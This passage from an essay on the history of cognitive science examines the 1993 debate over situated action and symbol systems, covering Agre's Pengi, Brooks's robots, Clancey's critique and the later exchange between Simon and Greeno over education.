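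These predictions test the models more than the framework. When a set of productions gets the button presses wrong, its builders can write a better set without giving up the hypothesis that people are symbol systems. A correct prediction is also weak evidence for that hypothesis. If people calmly carry on with the Tower of Hanoi after an interruption, this is evidence that they work from what they see, but a circuit built like Pengi could do the same.

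Defenders of the framework can fairly reply that scientists judge any broad doctrine by how research under it goes over decades, and Vera and Simon did appeal to 35 years of successful simulations. But Pengi and Brooks's robots don't belong in that record just because their signals can be called symbols. Their builders were trying to do without the methods whose success the record is supposed to demonstrate.

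Agre also had a different idea of what the research was for. In his 1990 review of Suchman's book, in a passage that Slezak quotes, he distinguished computers that work in isolation from those meant to "occupy an important place in the lives of real people". Slezak objected that this played down, or even abandoned, AI's aim since Alan Turing of building machines that are intelligent on their own. The objection is fair if the question is how minds work, since a photocopier can be badly designed for its users whether or not they think in symbols. For the same reason, a successful simulation of a person solving a puzzle does little to answer the question Agre raised in the review. Vera and Simon thought the two concerns were complementary, and focused on the role of symbols because they saw it as the central disagreement.

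### Does "symbol" explain Pengi?

Agre had a direct interest in how broadly the word "symbol" applies, because Vera and Simon had used it for Pengi's "the bee that is chasing me".

The word "symbol" also covers conventional names, such as the entry in Spector's course notes stating that block-213 is at position 427, 991, next to bee-23. A program with such entries can tell whether the block in front of it is the one it kicked a minute ago, which Pengi can't, but it has to correct the position whenever the block moves. The two programs need different machinery and make different mistakes. Applying the word "symbol" to both doesn't explain these differences, which come from the markers, the visual operations and the gates.

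Still, the term doesn't have to hide the difference. English has both names and pronouns, and nobody overlooks how they differ just because grammarians call both words. But Vera and Simon did hide the difference when they called Pengi's phrase "no different in kind" from "the largest blocking disk", since their own program assigns that disk to a variable.

Agre kept the distinction between "deictic" and "objective" in his 1997 book. Its index lists them separately under both ontology (what sorts of things a system takes the world to contain) and intentionality (the way in which actions and thoughts are about things). In the chapter *Representation and indexicality* (1997), he did not object to representations as such. People use all sorts of them, he wrote, from cookbooks to the maps of the visual field that the brain forms early in seeing. He rejected the assumption that an action is about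 a cup because the person has a mental representation of the cup. He proposed that the most basic forms of representation are aspects of a pattern of interaction with the world over time. Vera and Simon had already replied to a similar idea, arguing that such a pattern needs a change of state inside the agent. The two positions are partly compatible, since a pattern of interaction can include an internal state, but they differ over whether that state alone is enough to represent the cup.

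In one respect, Agre had by then also become more critical of Pengi than Vera and Simon had been. He compared it with RA, an earlier program of his that moved blocks in a simulated world and reasoned through its situation afresh at every step. In RA's world, the blocks came with their names attached, so the program never had to work out which block a name referred to. Pengi had no such names, and it couldn't rely on anything staying in place because the game was partly random and the bees were hostile. It also saw the board from above and had no body to give it a definite position, so every part of the board might matter at any time. It could keep track of a particular object only by following it across the screen, which Agre likened to RA's use of names to keep track of blocks. He concluded that Pengi had not been the clear-cut alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

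This is a real concession to Vera and Simon, because a marker that stays on a moving object works partly like a name while it stays there. But Agre thought that when AI researchers call an innovation nothing new, they are right in some ways and wrong in others, and that it takes a great deal of effort to find out which. One reason is that someone can always describe a new program in the old terms, as having knowledge or carrying out plans, however its builders prefer to describe it. Asking for a working alternative then amounts to asking people to express their disagreement in the language they dispute. Agre had also been on both sides of such an argument, since he and Terry Winograd had each said in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than he made them sound.

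### Two stricter standards

Wells (1996), whose argument Dawson summarises, later argued that Vera and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system left out universal computation, which Newell and Simon had required in 1976. Brooks's robots are not universal, so Wells concluded that they are not physical symbol systems and cannot count as examples of the symbolic approach.

A standard exercise from the theory of computation shows how having a fixed number of states limits the robots. Suppose a machine has to read a row of opening brackets and then check that the same number of closing brackets follows. With ten internal states and no other memory, it can't do this reliably even for rows of up to ten, because there are eleven possible counts, from zero to ten, and at least two of them must leave it in the same state. It then treats those two rows alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.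 Adding states raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A universal machine can use one program for rows of any length if it has enough memory to write down its count. Real computers run out of memory too, but adding more solves the problem without any change to the program. Brooks built his robots from networks of small machines with a fixed number of states, so he would have had to redesign them to use extra memory, and the same is true of Pengi's gates.

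Wells's argument is hard to answer if "physical symbol system" keeps its 1976 meaning. Vera and Simon came close to that meaning when they wrote of patterns of arbitrary complexity in their conclusion, but they did not apply it to the robots. If they had dropped universality and kept the broader class, they would have been defending a different hypothesis from Newell and Simon's, one that is much easier to satisfy.

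Dawson found another standard in the work of Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading defender of the symbolic approach. For Pylyshyn, a cognitive theory explains behaviour by the content of a person's representations, that is, by how they represent the world. A state can designate something without having such content. Pylyshyn's theory of vision relies on a basic operation called indexing, which picks out an object and keeps track of it without representing any of its features. He called this operation non-representational and non-cognitive. Pengi's markers do something very similar when they stay on a moving bee. Pylyshyn thus had grounds for denying that the markers were symbols, though most of his indexing work that Dawson cites was published after 1993.

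Pylyshyn's standard is a less damaging objection to Vera and Simon than Wells's. Vera and Simon took the idea that an expression can designate an object without describing it almost unchanged from Newell and Simon. If designation is too weak a basis for a theory of mind, Newell and Simon's 1976 account already had that weakness. But when Vera and Simon classed Brooks's robots and Pengi as symbol systems, they dropped a requirement that Newell and Simon had made explicit.

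## The other replies, Vera and Simon's answers and the later debate

Agre's reply was one of four to Vera and Simon in an issue that *Cognitive Science* devoted to situated action. The issue opens with a six-page piece by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, followed by Vera and Simon's 42-page article. Replies by Greeno and Moore, Agre, and Suchman come next, in that order, and Vera and Simon answer all three together. dblp's online contents list for volume 17 (1993) places William Clancey's 30-page reply after this exchange. Vera and Simon answered Clancey separately.

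All the critics were already familiar with the argument. Four of them had commented on drafts, and Clancey's preprint cites a draft by page number. The two sides still disagreed in print about what the claims of situated action were.

In his introduction, Norman wrote that the two traditions did not seem to contradict each other, and that they emphasised different behaviours and methods of study. He attributed much of the quarrel to the social structure of science, in which supporters of a new approach stress the flaws of the old one, while its defenders play down its difficulties and question whether the new approach is new.

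Dawson adopts this description and calls the dispute a clash of cultures. He compares it with the earlier argument over neural networks, in which critics had also questioned the networks' power and novelty. His example of the first half of the pattern is Terry Winograd's career. Winograd became known for SHRDLU, a symbolic program that carried out typed commands about a simulated world of blocks, but he and Flores later argued in their book that computers cannot understand language. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published four reviews of the book that differed widely, including one by Suchman and one by Clancey.

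Vera and Simon's central claim, that situated action was symbol processing all along, fits Norman's description of how defenders of an old approach behave. But his explanation of why people argue this way does not establish who was right about a given example.

### The canoe in the rapids

Suchman's book describes a canoeist who plans a route down a stretch of rapids before setting out. She wrote that when it comes to handling the canoe in the current, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on whatever skills you have. Vera and Simon took her to mean that the plan serves no purpose once the descent begins, which they thought experienced canoeists would find extremely counterintuitive. They replied that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and might go over a waterfall or split their head on a rock. They added that stunt performers often say planning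 is 99 per cent of the work of a stunt.

Vera and Simon thought a good plan for running rapids includes a general route and strategies for recovering from deviations. They thought planning matters most where mistakes are hard to undo. Student pilots spend many hours in simulators, where they can practise such strategies safely. They then have less planning to do in the air, but they still need the strategies.

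Suchman's account was less extreme than the sentence Vera and Simon attacked. On the same page, she said that the plan helps the canoeist get into the best position to use those skills. Vera and Simon acknowledged in a footnote that she had retreated a little, but called her discussion "at best, contradictory". Her two statements are compatible if they concern different parts of the descent. A plan can determine that the canoe will pass to the left of a large rock, and so keep it away from the waterfall, but not which stroke to make when an eddy swings the bow round, because nobody on the bank knows that this will happen. Vera and Simon were right that the choice of route can be a matter of life and death, and "abandon" was a poor word for what happens to the plan.

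Suchman and Vera and Simon also disagreed about skill itself. Suchman thought people rely on skill where the plan stops. Vera and Simon regarded skill as a store of symbolic strategies, and they counted strategies as plans. By their usage, a canoeist who responds to an eddy in a practised way is still following a plan. An experimenter could measure how much planning helps by comparing canoeists who had studied the rapids with equally skilled ones who had not, but this would not show whether their skills consisted of symbols.

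The argument about Suchman's book lasted another ten years. In 2003, the *Journal of the Learning Sciences* published a set of comments on the book, including one by Vera. Suchman responded to the commentators in *Reading and writing* (2003).

### Three quarters of half a cup

The background to Greeno and Moore's disagreement with Vera and Simon was research on education. A favourite example in that research was a member of Weight Watchers who had to measure out three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. Vera and Simon traced the example to a chapter by Olivia de la Rocha.

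The dieter filled a cup, removed half, spread that half out in a circle and cut away a quarter of it. This took away one eighth of a cup and left three eighths. The dieter did not need to multiply the fractions to get that number and then try to measure it.

Slezak reports that the dieter had studied calculus, so ignorance of fractions was not the explanation. In a 1989 book about Simon's influence, Greeno used the case to argue that people can use resources in the situation "rather than symbolic computation". He asked whether cognitive science was fundamentally limited because it dealt only with such computation.

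Vera and Simon replied that knowledge about handling real objects can be symbolic too. A person may know how to multiply fractions and how to divide a portion of cheese without connecting the two, because storing something as symbols doesn't automatically link it to everything else stored that way. They saw this as an instance of the old problem of transfer, that people often fail to use in one setting what they learned in another. They shared Greeno's worry that much of what children learn in school is of little use outside it, but thought this had no bearing on whether the mind processes symbols.

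Slezak took their side on this. He thought Greeno had wrongly inferred that people use no symbols at all from the fact that they don't consciously calculate. Descartes explained depth perception as a calculation from the different positions of the two eyes, but he did not mean that people are aware of calculating. Slezak also cited Peter Wason's selection task, a test of logical reasoning on which people do better when the problem involves a realistic situation than when the same problem is abstract. This difference doesn't show that people solve the realistic version without symbols. Slezak's point refutes Greeno's inference from the cottage cheese example but, as with the driver on the bend, it doesn't show that symbols are involved.

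In their 1993 reply, *Situativity and Symbols*, Greeno and Moore presented the dispute as a choice about which kind of cognition to treat as the general case. Vera and Simon chose symbol processing and took situated action to be one form of it. Greeno and Moore chose interaction with things and other people, and held that symbols play a part in some of these activities. On this view, a driver who slows down at a sign warning of a bend is using a symbol, but a driver who sees the bend and turns need not be using one.

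Slezak read Greeno and Moore's reply as allowing for mental representations. He thought they objected to one conception of them, modelled on the symbols that people use to communicate. Clancey made that objection the centre of his reply.

### Clancey's charge of a category error

Clancey worked at the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto and had come to the subject from expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. Clancey (1993) argued in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation* that Vera and Simon had made a category error by treating processes in the brain as the same kind of thing as the words and diagrams that people make and read.

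Clancey explained the error by distinguishing two kinds of representation. A first-person representation is one that somebody perceives and interprets, such as a drawing or a journal article. A third-person representation is a correspondence that an outside observer finds, such as the one a neurobiologist discovers between points on an animal's retina and groups of its neurons. A diagram of this correspondence is a first-person representation for the neurobiologist who draws it, but not for the animal, which has never read such a diagram.

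The same distinction applies to Vera and Simon's example of DNA. A biologist can show that a sequence contains information about an organism, but the organism does not interpret its own DNA as meaning anything. Clancey thought that calling DNA symbolic, without saying for whom, hid what happens when a person uses a symbol.

It is less clear that this was a category error. Clancey began his article with a 1980 passage in which Newell called it a hypothesis that the symbols in a physical symbol system include the ones people use every day. Newell had therefore distinguished two kinds of symbols and proposed that they were alike. To refute him, Clancey needed to show that the brain works differently.

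Clancey's alternative drew on the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. In the symbolic account, perception supplies a description of the world, reasoning works on the description, and the motor system carries out the result. Clancey proposed that perceiving and moving shape each other as they develop, and that groups of neurons form new organisations during the activity itself. Each activation strengthens the connections involved, which makes a similar coordination more likely next time, so the brain can learn without storing a description of what it did. Clancey treated deliberation as behaviour of the whole person, who might write a sentence, read it, notice something wrong and write another. He presented these ideas as highly simplified hypotheses.

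Clancey also denied that a system is situated just because it reacts quickly or relies on what it can see. He was answering Vera and Simon, who had cited Larkin's DiBS as a symbolic program that works mostly from the display in front of it. For Clancey, "situated" referred to the mechanism that coordinates perception and action, and DiBS had the wrong mechanism. Such programs are therefore not counterexamples to his view, but the programs built as alternatives to symbol processing were also at best partial examples of what he meant. He made this point about Brooks's robots, whose fixed wiring could not reproduce human learning.

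### Vending machines, cats and people

Clancey's other complaint was close to Agre's objection that almost anything can seem symbolic. Clancey wrote that Vera and Simon's "symbol system" put vending machines in the same class as expert systems, Soar, cats and people, and he asked what the term could then explain.

A vending machine that charges two coins for a drink illustrates the problem. The first coin puts the machine into a state in which one more coin will release the drink. This state stands for the coin already paid and changes what the machine does next, so it fits Vera and Simon's broad definition of a symbol. The machine would not meet their stricter definition of a symbol system, but they had not required Brooks's robots to meet it either. Clancey allowed that the term might once have helped to distinguish cognitive psychology from behaviourism, which avoided explanations in terms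 of mental states. But he thought it was too coarse to help anyone design a better robot.

Despite his accusation, he expected symbolic models to remain useful for describing behaviour, for teaching, and for controlling robots such as Navlab in stable surroundings. In his abstract, he accepted that "symbol" could usefully describe words, smoke signals, neural maps and icons, provided scientists studied the differences between them. He also agreed with Vera and Simon that psychologists needed a clearer statement of the claims of situated action.

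But Clancey did not accept their record of successful simulations as evidence about the brain. "We can model anything symbolically", he wrote, and he wanted to know what people could do that the programs could not. His objection is fair, because a simulation can succeed without working the way its subject does. Meteorologists can simulate a storm without supposing that the storm contains their equations. But this doesn't show that the mind is like a storm. It could be like a calculator, which does have the same kind of process inside it as its simulation.

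### Five categories and an unanswered question

Vera and Simon rejected the charge of conflation. According to Slezak, they distinguished five categories of symbol and said that all symbols are patterned and denote something. They complained that Clancey's assertions were "almost entirely unbuttressed by empirical evidence". They wrote that cognitive psychology was an empirical science and that researchers should "get out of the armchair" and get on with the job.

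The exchange ended there, with neither side conceding the main point. Slezak was struck by how unyielding it was, with each side accusing the other of misrepresentation and confusion. He thought Vera and Simon had answered many of the situated claims well, but he did not think the five categories answered Clancey. Someone can know that a thought differs from a written sentence and still assume that both get their meaning in the same way. Slezak found this assumption in Newell, who in 1986 had explained the symbol system hypothesis by pointing to books and to the fish as a symbol of Christianity.

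Slezak also doubted that empirical work alone could settle the debate. The evidence available when Copernicus published was not enough to decide between his system and Ptolemy's, and Slezak thought the evidence about cognition would likewise fit both sides' views. His argument is persuasive about simulations of behaviour, which both sides could accept. It is less persuasive about Clancey's claims that the brain stores no descriptions and forms new organisations of neurons as it acts, since Vera and Simon could reasonably ask for evidence of those claims.

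Slezak thought the deeper issue was how a symbol in the head comes to mean anything. A computer responds only to the form of its symbols, so the same program could run the same way whether its symbols stood for disks on pegs or boxes in a warehouse. A book is about something because people can read it. If mental symbols worked like books, there would have to be a reader inside the head, and that reader's understanding would also need explaining.

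Slezak described the problem as a relation between an agent, a representation and the world. Greeno, on one reading, wanted to remove the representation so that the agent could deal with the world directly. The philosopher George Berkeley had removed the external world. Slezak proposed removing the agent, meaning the supposed reader in the head. A mental representation would then get its content from its relations to other representations and to the world, as long as these relations made intelligent behaviour possible. By this standard, Brooks's robots had representations, but none whose meaning depended on an observer.

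This proposal is closer to Vera and Simon's view than Slezak's criticism suggests. They had written that perceptual and motor processes connect a symbol system with its surroundings and so give its symbols their meaning. In their example, the symbol CAT designates cats because of what it allows the system to do, and no interpreter inside the system has to read it.

But their account is incomplete because it does not explain what makes the use of a symbol mistaken. Suppose a fox at dusk causes the system to create the symbol CAT. Vera and Simon would call this an error, but the fox caused the symbol just as a cat would have done, and the system may go on to treat the fox as a cat. They need some further reason why the symbol designates only cats. Vera and Simon said they could not set out a whole theory of denotation, and referred readers to the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke.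 Slezak had no complete answer either, and wrote that what would count as the right causal relationship was "the big question".

### The argument moves to education

Vera and Simon had said that the educational side of situated research, which they associated with Greeno and the anthropologist Jean Lave, did not fundamentally conflict with the symbolic approach. Simon and Greeno's next dispute, however, was about education.

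In *Situated Learning and Education*, Anderson, Reder and Simon (1996) argued that advocates of situated learning had overstated four claims: that action is grounded in the concrete situation where it occurs, that knowledge does not transfer between tasks, that abstract training is of little use, and that teaching must take place in complex social settings. In the *Education Week* article *Debate Over How Children Learn is Reignited*, Viadero (1996) reported that their paper had revived the controversy.

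Anderson, Reder and Simon counted one of the disputed experiments, then almost ninety years old, as evidence that abstract instruction helps. Children practised throwing darts at an underwater target, and some also learned how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, the children who had learned the principle adapted better.

Greeno replied in 1997 with *On Claims That Answer the Wrong Questions*. *A Critique of Situated Cognition*, a summary of the dispute by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), reports that he reinterpreted the result by suggesting that the explanation could have helped the children attend to the dart's path before and after it entered the water, and so interact better with the situation. Greeno also distinguished abstraction from generality. Students who learn correct rules for manipulating algebraic symbols, but not what the expressions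 represent, have learned something abstract that they cannot use widely. His reading of the experiment is plausible, but in offering it he concedes that teaching an abstract principle can help, which was the practical point at issue.

Three years later, the opponents published a joint statement, *Perspectives on Learning, Thinking, and Activity* (Anderson, Greeno, Reder and Simon, 2000). They wrote that continuing the debate would obscure important points of agreement. They agreed that learning can be general and abstractions can be useful, although sometimes they are not. They also agreed that people learn both in groups and alone, and that none of their findings supported simple policies for schools.

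Their example of an orchestra shows how much the two perspectives still differed. From the cognitive perspective, rehearsing with the orchestra and practising at home are two contexts in which a musician acquires different skills. From the situative perspective, which was Greeno's, both are parts of a socially organised musical practice in which the group learns to coordinate its playing and each musician learns to interact more effectively with an instrument. Anderson and colleagues thought both descriptions were needed for the time being and hoped later research would unify them. They did not discuss whether a violinist's skill consists of symbols.
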